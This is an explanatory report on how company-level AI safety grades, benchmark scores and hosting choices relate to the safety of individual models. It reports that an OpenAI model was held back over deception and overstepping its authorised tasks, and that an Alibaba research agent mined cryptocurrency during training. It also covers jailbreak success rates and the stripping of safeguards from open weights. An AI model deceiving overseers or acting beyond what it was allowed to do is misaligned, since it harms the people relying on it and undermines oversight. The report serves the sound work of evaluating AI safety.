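All four benchmark indicators used the same model version for each company, but the other evidence sometimes came from different versions. Reviewers judged xAI's testing by Grok 4.1, its watermarking and privacy by Grok 4.2, and its benchmark performance by Grok 4.3. Meta has no benchmark results, so its D- for Current Harms is based on the other five indicators.

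Anthropic's entry is also odd because Opus 4.7 was not its most capable model. Anthropic had restricted the release of Claude Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute says found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 did worse than a Mythos preview on tests related to biological weapons and hacking. In June, Anthropic released another model, Fable 5, and the US government ordered it suspended within days. The index came out in July, but its evidence ended on June 3, so the grade doesn't cover that release either.

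Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall scores don't match their component scores. The model scored 0.00 on the social bias test in HELM Safety, but its reported average of 0.87 is the mean of the other four tests. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. An exact zero may well come from a failure to read the model's answers, in which case leaving it out is sensible, but the sheet has no note about the omission. On AIR-Bench, the overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores, which range from 0.81 to 0.85, so it can't be a weighted average of them.

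Benchmarks had little influence on the Current Harms grades, as a comparison of Google DeepMind with xAI shows. Their models have identical averages on three of the four benchmark indicators, and xAI's did better on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a massive scale. None of the benchmark indicators covers image generation, so this serious problem appeared in the incident record but could not have appeared in the test results.

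Some incidents listed under a developer involve products or systems that somebody else at least partly controlled, though they may still be relevant to the developer's grade. The entry for Google DeepMind includes lawsuits over Character.AI, a chatbot that another company designed and ran. The plaintiffs called Google a co-creator because it had supplied money, staff and technology, while Google said that Character.AI was separate and managed its own models. Anthropic's entry covers press reports that Claude, inside a US military targeting system, may have been involved in a strike on an Iranian school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this.

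### SaferAI's narrower ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer explains how it will identify catastrophic risks from its models and keep them acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and banking. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. Each criterion has a fixed weight and a score from 0 to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

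Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 51%, so even the leaders could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's framework left more to its own discretion. Other raters also give credit for published research and model documentation, but that can't fully explain the difference. The Institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, and Google DeepMind still scored higher there, with a C to Meta's C-. The Institute's reviewers made their own judgements and had newer versions of both frameworks. The two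 schemes share too many indicators and too much evidence for their agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI to count as independent confirmation.

SaferAI's method is easier to check than the AI Safety Index's, because its paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. Readers can't check an individual reviewer's grade in the Index this way. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Readers can use the quotations and reasons to judge whether G42 deserved its marks.

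But a framework that looks good on paper may not work well in practice. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold but set it too high to matter. It could also ignore its own rules. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings website in July 2026.

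Other company ratings are harder to rely on. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project that covered similar ground, has not changed since September 2025. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate April 2026 assessment of several developers' risk management from UC Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence earlier scored companies against 42 recommended policies, and the best company met 82%. The gap between that 82% and SaferAI's 34% is probably due more to different criteria than to any decline in the companies, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing companies scored against the same criteria.

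### What no model test can see

A company grade is a natural place to record facts about the developer that testing a model can't show, such as whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, whether an employee who notices a problem can report it safely, and who has the final say on a release. These facts also affect models that don't exist yet.

According to the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, though Meta and Google DeepMind have shared some details of theirs. Reviewers also compared policies with what happened to people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment if the executives wanted to go ahead. OpenAI also disclosed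 that outside testers had finished only after broad use of the model inside the company, while Meta reported the opposite order, a difference that a test score would not show.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it considers how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. Those assessments concern whether a model can help a hacker, which is a separate question from whether a hacker can copy the model. SaferAI gives companies credit for promises about security, which is not the same as checking that the weights are secure.

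Relying on public information also makes a company that discloses little look like one with bad practices. The Institute admits that it has difficulty telling the two apart, and that it must assume companies' official reports are true. Some reviewers found too little information to evaluate whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. All three companies failed the Governance domain. That grade is fair as a measure of how much assurance they give the public, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat their staff.

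### Whether the grades predict anything

Neither the index nor SaferAI's paper tests whether companies with higher grades later release safer models or have fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues leave even the link between written commitments and documented practice to future work.

The index's own figures allow a crude check against benchmark results. Current Harms has to come out first, because the benchmarks help determine that grade. Ranking the eight companies that have benchmark results by their other five domain grades, and comparing this with their ranking on each benchmark indicator, gives these rank correlations:

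| Benchmark indicator | Rank correlation with the other five domains |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 0.83 |
| HELM Safety | 0.72 |
| TrustLLM | 0.59 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.29 |

All four correlations are positive, which is mildly encouraging. But with only eight companies, a correlation must be above roughly 0.74 to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and only one is. The HELM Safety correlation drops to 0.53 if Gemini's average includes its missing zero. Z.ai has the best result on AIR-Bench but failed three of the five other domains. Robinson's warning also applies, because these correlations compare companies using one model from each. They don't measure how much one developer's models differ.

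Incidents are even harder to use. OpenAI has the second-highest grade and the longest entry for incidents, including several lawsuits over deaths, but the index has no figures for how many people use each product. The entries also mix very different events. Mistral's is a theft of its source code, and Alibaba Cloud's is a research agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training. A fair test would compare one edition's grades with later incidents per million conversations, separated by type and severity. The companies have the traffic data this would need.

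### The case for grading companies anyway

The people who make these grades mostly justify them for reasons that don't require the grades to predict how a model behaves. The Future of Life Institute wants to turn scattered claims into a comparison that ordinary readers can follow, and to show whether each company is improving. Stelling and colleagues say that when one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors can't easily call it impractical. They also cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation, especially when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hoped that its scores would encourage a "race to the top".

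Grading companies works only if they respond to their grades, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Since the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind's score has risen from 1.76 to 2.01 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.28, while Anthropic's has barely moved, from 2.64 to 2.66. All three companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause, even though the index grades safety frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show them unredacted documents. Stelling and colleagues also warn that public scoring can encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

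The improvements are hard to credit to the grades because the Institute added two indicators and a new reviewer for the latest edition, and several developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Some of those developers would presumably have expanded their frameworks without a grade.

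## How much one developer's models differ

A company's grade helps someone choose a model only if the company's models behave alike, and often they don't. On one set of jailbreak tests, scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 90 and its older GPT-4o got 51.

### Splitting the variance

Those scores come from *aiXamine* (2026), for which Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues ran 121 models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Five developers have at least three models each on the extended leaderboard, for a total of 31 models. Anthropic is not among the five because it has only two, and the count excludes models that one company built from another's weights. These 31 models are enough to estimate how much of the variation in jailbreak resistance is between developers.

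| Developer | Models | Lowest and highest score | Average | Squared distances within developer | Squared distances between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 45.6–73.6 | 56.9 | 1,251 | 1,417 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 54.5–99.5 | 87.4 | 2,356 | 2,717 |
| Meta | 5 | 47.8–67.6 | 57.1 | 202 | 566 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 51.4–91.9 | 80.3 | 1,123 | 631 |
| xAI | 3 | 47.4–78.1 | 66.2 | 544 | 7 |
| All | 31 | 45.6–99.5 | 67.7 | 5,476 | 5,338 |

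The within-developer column is based on the squared distance between each model's score and its developer's average. GPT-4o, for example, is 28.9 points below OpenAI's average. These squared distances add up to 5,476. The last column is based on the squared distance between each developer's average and the average of all 31 models, multiplied by the developer's number of models. These values add up to 5,338, so 49% of the total variation is between developers.

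That raw share can be too high, because averages of a few models differ partly by luck. If the developer made no difference at all, five groups of these sizes would still produce a share of about 13% on average. The usual correction divides each total by its degrees of freedom (the number of values free to vary). This gives 5,338 / 4 = 1,334 between developers and 5,476 / 26 = 211 within them. The 211 is the estimate of σ², the variance within a developer. The developer effect τ² is the difference between the two figures divided by 5.79, which is roughly the number of models per developer, adjusted for the unequal groups:

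τ² = (1,334 − 211) / 5.79 = 194

ρ = 194 / (194 + 211) = 0.48

So the intraclass correlation is about one half. A guess at an untested model's score that ignores its developer will typically be off by 20 points. Testing five of the developer's other models lowers the error to about 16. That helps, but 16 points is still a large error on a test where most of the models scored between 45 and 80.

The same calculation for other columns of the leaderboard gives quite different answers:

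| Score | Raw share between developers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 69% | 0.69 |
| Safety alignment (mostly refusing harmful requests) | 50% | 0.48 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 49% | 0.48 |
| Overall, averaging nine scores | 21% | 0.11 |

The overall score is the one people are most likely to quote, but it is also the score that a developer's name predicts least well. One reason is that developers' strengths and weaknesses cancel out in the overall score. Alibaba, for example, has the best average for jailbreak resistance and the worst for privacy. Another reason is that several of the nine scores depend heavily on model size, which varies a lot within each company.

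All these values of ρ are imprecise. Leaving out Alibaba's two smallest models raises ρ for jailbreaks from 0.48 to 0.71, and leaving out all of Alibaba's models lowers it to 0.35. Many of the 31 models are different sizes of the same release, so they are not a random sample.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 models from seven developers and had similar results. After adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests, differences between developers accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and 67% of that in jailbreak results. Correcting for luck, as above, reduces these figures to 34% and 57%.

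Comparing flagships can also hide differences within a company. On the overall score, Google's Gemini 3 is only 1.2 points behind GPT-5, but the average Google model is 6.8 points behind the average OpenAI model. Much of the 6.8-point gap comes from Google's very small models, which matter only to buyers whose apps run on them.

### Why models from one developer resemble each other

Models from one company usually share much of their training data, their training methods and the staff who decide what counts as a good answer, and they usually have to meet the same usage policy. Developers also train small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), which can pass on both good and bad behavior. These models can be very similar. For example, five models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters (individual weights), all scored between 98.6 and 99.5 on the jailbreak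 tests.

Some of this resemblance seems to extend across different behaviours. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) asked 18 models from six developers to fill a blank in short passages, choosing from options that ranged from good conduct to a particular fault. Five of the developers had models in every test. On 14 measures of faults, Anthropic came first or second 13 times and Meta came last 10 times.

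The ranking is less consistent than it looks, because five of the 14 measures concern kinds of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and two are the same measure with the scale reversed. One model with 8 billion parameters also accounts for much of Meta's position. Meta had the worst average on false balance (treating a well-supported and a poorly supported view as equals), but its Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three Anthropic models. Bosnjakovic found that differences within companies were about as large as differences between them, and calls the developer's record a prior (a starting estimate) that cannot replace measurement.

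Models from one developer also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are accurate. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. Some of this agreement may reflect the questions, since one wrong answer can be much more tempting than the others.

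This matters when one model is used to check another. If a tutoring app uses a second model from the same company to check the first one's answers, the second will approve any mistake it would have made itself. Multiple-choice errors are not the same as safety failures, but the problem probably isn't limited to arithmetic. A checker from another developer is probably better, though two accurate models from different companies may still share many errors.

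### Why they differ

Size is the most obvious cause. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gains only about 3 more points by 27 billion. The two smallest models were far worse than the rest of the family at resisting jailbreaks but better on safety alignment, scoring around 95 where the larger models scored about 86. A buyer therefore can't assume that a small model is just a slightly less safe version of a larger one.

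Moving to a developer's newer model can change behaviour more than switching to another developer would. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models with five jailbreak methods in *ForesightSafety Bench*. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. For Meta's models, the success rate rose from 4% against Llama 3.3 70B to 30% against Llama 4 Maverick. Bosnjakovic found the newer generation did better in 26 of 30 comparisons across four developers, so improvement is common, at least for the faults in that study. But Deniz and colleagues found GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall and 21.7 points lower on privacy.

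Developers also adapt models for particular purposes. DeepSeek tuned Speciale, a version of its V3.2 model, for long chains of reasoning. Jailbreaks worked on Speciale 45% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues think that specialised reasoning ability crowded out safety, but DeepSeek may instead have done less safety training on Speciale. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

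Sometimes the difference between one developer's models comes from the deployment rather than the weights. In the tests for *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for refusing harmful requests and GPT-4o scored 0.57. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 1.00, while its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89. Both perfect scores came entirely from moderation in the developers' APIs, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are good evidence about those deployments, but they don't measure how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have answered.

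Release pressure is harder to measure. A company racing a competitor might cut short the safety work on one model but not the next, and outsiders would rarely know.

### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

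The Future of Life Institute's latest grade for OpenAI, published in July, was a C. Anyone who judged OpenAI's models by that grade would have rated GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 equally, although OpenAI thought only one of them was fit to release.

Updating the grade in October would not have helped much, because the episode gives reasons both to lower and to raise a company rating. OpenAI had trained a model that failed its alignment tests, but those tests caught the problem and the company gave up a planned release. A rater of company practices could reasonably raise OpenAI's grade for this, but a customer who took the higher grade as a verdict on GPT-6.1 would have been badly misled. OpenAI's willingness to release GPT-6.2 does not show how much safer that model is. Measuring the improvement would require scores for both models on the same tests.

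The case also shows a bias in public safety tables, which consist almost entirely of released models. If a developer holds back its worst models, its published scores will be better and closer together than the scores of all the models it has trained. This matters little to customers, who only get the released models, but those models are the wrong sample for judging what a company runs internally.

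### How much of the difference is noise

Safety tests usually use another AI model to judge whether each response is safe, and judges disagree. Messing (2026) measured this disagreement in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Four models answered the prompts, and three AI judges rated 141 of the responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from the item-by-judge interaction, which is disagreement about particular responses that isn't explained by some judges being stricter overall.

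These percentages describe the uncertainty in the average safety score, so they don't mean that 43.8% of the difference between two models comes from the judge. If one judge is stricter with every model, all the scores fall and the gaps between them stay the same. The interaction is more worrying for comparisons. If a judge marks down one company's style of refusal, all that company's models will lose points, and the result will look like a developer effect. This kind of noise makes ρ too high, whereas errors that affect each model separately make it too low.

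Several results suggest that judges don't account for most of the differences between models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the model under test, the judge and the "auditor", an AI that plays the user. All the tested models were versions of Qwen3.5, in three sizes, with and without their refusal behaviour. The tested model had the largest effect size, at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (the three need not add up to 1). They argue that differences between judges largely cancel when testers compare models, though they did not measure how much. Deniz and colleagues also scored all their tests with two judges and got nearly identical results.

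A model's safety ranking can also depend on the benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 13 open models, pairing the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scoring method from each. The scoring method caused more variation than the prompts did. Models in the middle of the ranking and those fine-tuned for a particular field changed rank the most. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy or hate, where more depends on context.

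Small gaps between one developer's models are particularly suspect. Gautam and colleagues found that a single run of a model with its safeguards intact was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average, so a 5-point gap between two models tested once each could easily be noise. In tests of 20 models from May and June 2025, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) found OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models within 2.4 points of one another. Contreras, who built the testing tool, found no statistically significant difference between any two of the 20 models, even though the best and worst were 34 points apart. The analysis had only ten scores per model, one for each type of harm.

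Large gaps between models' scores are less likely to be due to sampling error. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the sampling error in a model's score was at most a quarter of the standard deviation across models, or about 6% of the variance. But even a reliable difference can reflect something other than safety. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on one of their tests, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. The test counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent.

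### When the developer's record is worth using

A developer's record is most useful when a model hasn't been tested but closely related models have. These should be from the same generation, of roughly similar size, built for the same purpose and behind the same safeguards. For example, if Alibaba had released a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with the same training, a jailbreak score near 99 would have been a sensible guess. The record should also concern the same behaviour. Based on the figures above, a company's history on privacy is a much better guide to its next model than its overall average is.

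A developer's record deserves little weight when the new model is a different generation, a much smaller version or a specialised one, or when the good scores came from a filter that the new model will not have. It also deserves less weight if the developer's past models were inconsistent. A typical Meta model was 7 points from the company's average on the jailbreak tests, while a typical OpenAI model was 19 points from its company's average. These figures are rough because they come from few models at each company.

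Once someone has tested the model itself, the developer's record hardly matters. Suppose a developer's models average 80 on the jailbreak tests and its new model scores 60, with a standard error of 4 points. The standard way to combine the average and the new score is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The within-developer variance is 211 and the test's is 4² = 16, so the test gets 211 / (211 + 16), or 93% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 61. With a much cruder test, whose standard error is 8 points, the estimate would still be only 65. A school that can get even a rough test of the model in its tutoring app should therefore give that test far more weight than the developer's record.

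## When model weights are copied, modified and hosted

The tutoring app in the running example uses a fine-tuned and quantized copy of its developer's model. Because the copy keeps the original's name, readers may assume it keeps the safety rating too. How reasonable that assumption is depends mostly on how the weights were changed.

### Further training

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it less safe, but fine-tuning can have that effect anyway. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, which are public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They used versions with no safety-related questions and repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.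 They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark each model fulfilled.

The share of fulfilled requests rose substantially in every case, and the results became less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly with identical settings except the random seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Results also generally varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original. One fine-tuned Llama model responded to a request for abuse aimed at Asian students with a reprimand, then produced the abuse when the researchers ran the same prompt again.

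To find the cause, the researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less harm, and one pass through the Dolly questions made the model safer. So the main problem seems to be the unfamiliar content or format of the answers, not the training process itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the researchers tested those versions, some of the increase may come from models learning to answer questions at all. Second, fulfilling a request isn't always harmful. When a user wanted insults for a family dinner, one Llama model offered a bland remark about the economy, which the benchmark counted as fulfilment.

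After training on the same data through OpenAI's own interface, GPT-4o-mini instead fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which outsiders can't inspect.

Results for published models are more mixed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) surveyed public models derived from a few small originals, selected a varied group, and compared each one with the instruction-tuned original on five safety benchmarks. The eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B group scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the original. But one of the eight is Meta's raw model from before instruction tuning, so it is not derived from the original. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. About two thirds of the remaining loss comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, which lost 14.2 points,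 while Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2.

The four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.7 points higher than the original on average. One of them, a coding model, lost 13.5 points. Another, tuned to call other software, gained 18.5 points but did almost 30 points worse on tests of whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, so a buyer might not consider it an improvement. Some of the derived models had been deliberately made less safe, so the averages don't estimate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The descriptions on the download pages were a poor guide to the results, even when they mentioned safety.

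A buyer shouldn't assume that a specialised version of a model is safer than the original, as medical models show. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese medical conversations that became more adversarial over several turns. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model built from it, scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than the models they were built from, but UltraMedical was consistently safer. Medical training therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but preventing this probably takes deliberate work.

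*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examined fine-tuning methods that save computing power by training only a small number of parameters. Safety scores fell by 2.58 points on average, but the direction of change was not consistent. The fine-tuning method and the original model affected safety much more than settings such as the length of training.

The average loss in these comparisons of real derivatives is fairly modest, but the average is little help to someone choosing a particular model, because one derivative is 14 points worse than its original and another is 18 points better. People can also deliberately remove the safeguards from open weights, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists for evaluating the resulting models before people use them.

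### Lower precision

Quantization is supposed to preserve the model's behaviour. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size so that it can run on a laptop or phone.

A modified copy is sometimes almost as safe as the original. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked five linguists to rate answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. Of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers, 7.36% were unsafe, compared with 7.77% for a 4-bit copy made with a method called QUIK.

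The same method did badly on a different model. These are the percentages of safe answers to the same questions, this time according to an AI judge that agreed with the linguists 92% of the time:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit, AWQ method | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit, QUIK method | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit, QUIP# method | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK was the best of the three methods for Llama and the worst for Mistral. A host that chose QUIK because of the Llama result and then used it for Mistral would have lost more than 8 points, which could not have been predicted from the Llama result.

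A host that checks only whether a copy still writes well may not notice such a loss. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, another popular 4-bit method, refused harmful requests 12 to 68 points less often, even though their writing quality stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which gained 8 points on a standard quality measure. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 results and confirmed all of these cases. Copies in GGUF, a format common on personal computers, were much more stable. At 5 bits or more, their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

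In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on three small models. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. On a different test, in which the reply already began with a few compliant words, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

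Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, which keeps their overall size but destroys their pattern, produced an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on exactly how a particular tool rounded a particular model's weights, which can't be determined from the number of bits. Another 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either model's behaviour.

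This helps explain why earlier studies disagree. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the research on quantizing finished models as inconclusive. Even for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy refused more often than the original. The two tests used different prompts as well as different tools, but neither result could replace a test of someone else's copy.

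The evidence on 8-bit copies is more reassuring, because none of those in Kaya's tests had a significantly different rate of harmful answers from its original. This makes it more plausible that CAISI's results for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 also apply to the 16-bit version, although GLM-5.2 is far larger than any model in Kaya's study.

### Serving software

Weights also need a program, called an inference engine, to run them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 of these engines in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five open models on five popular engines, keeping the weights, hardware, precision and prompts the same, and compared the results with those from a standard reference program.

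Some scores were nearly the same on every engine. Qwen3 30B's scores on a set of school mathematics problems, for example, differed by less than a tenth of a point. But a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, an engine that many people use on their own computers. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points across engines.

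The largest gaps came from default settings that users could easily miss. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the prompt, even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also penalised the model for repeating itself, which is a problem when a long calculation needs the same numbers several times. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's mathematics score by almost 12 points. Some smaller differences remained after the settings matched, because engines add numbers in different orders and round them differently. None of these numerical causes consistently raised or lowered scores.

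Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found that the software used to run a model affects some models' scores much more than others'. With randomness turned off, Gemma-3-1B's scores differed from the reference by at most 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama-3.2-1B's differed by up to 0.055. The changes were larger on factual questions than on tests of social bias, but neither tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

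Hosts also save money by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, which can slightly change the arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether this affects safety. In a first study of three small models, batching changed 0.51% of safety results, according to an automatic scorer. Manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were differently worded refusals that the scorer had misclassified.

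A larger study of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, with more changes towards refusal than towards compliance. Batching therefore seems to be a minor concern for most models. Hosts still concerned about it can use software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. In a test of 55 results that had appeared to change, 22 changed again with the standard software and none changed with the batch-independent version.

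### Different hosts

A host chooses the precision, the engine and the settings all at once, and usually tells customers only some of them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that the thing a customer uses is therefore a particular service and not simply a model. They define it as:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p is the provider (the host) and π is the protocol, the format software uses to send requests and receive replies. W is the limit on how much text the model can take into account, C is the price, L is the speed, R is the reliability and t is the time of measurement. Two services are the same only if all eight match, so a host's service this month may differ from its service last month.

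The study measured service behaviour, not safety. Its data and authors come from AI Ping, a company that routes customers' requests among hosts and so has a commercial reason to emphasise differences between them, but the differences were large. Among 29 hosts in late 2025, listed prices for a model tended to cluster, while speed, text limits and error handling varied more. In one comparison, choosing among hosts gave DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% more throughput than using the developer's service.

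Some of these differences could plausibly affect safety. For example, a host that discards the oldest text when a conversation becomes too long might discard the app's safety instructions. Li and colleagues mention that hosts vary numerical precision and safety filters, but the definition doesn't list either separately. A safety rater who borrowed the definition would need to add both, and could probably leave out the price.

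Hosts can change a model's behaviour. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the Chinese company Moonshot that some hosts' versions of its open model, Kimi K2, were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called external tools. Developers make mistakes on their own servers too. Anthropic disclosed a bug, unnoticed for weeks, that had kept its software from choosing the most likely next word, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts.

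### Checking which model is answering

A host might also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that secretly switching models would invalidate benchmark results obtained through that host. A dishonest host could recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

The clearest cases of model substitution come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models outside the developers' own channels, and found that substitution was widespread. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. These findings are weak evidence about established hosts, which have more to lose, but someone who buys from a cheap reseller because GPT-5 is rated safe may get a model the rating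 doesn't cover.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which a different model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only some. Dilution is harder to catch. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of some type of request, and a host secretly sends a tenth of those requests to a model that does so 20% of the time. The overall rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, almost three times the rate the customer expects, even though nine requests in ten still go to the right model.

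Testers who have the weights can check a host by comparing its output with what a trusted copy would have written. DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The tester and the host use the same random seed, or turn randomness off, so more than 98% of tokens normally match if the host is honest. From the size of the remaining mismatches, DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller differences, such as a slight change in the randomness setting, were harder to detect when the tester and host used different chips.

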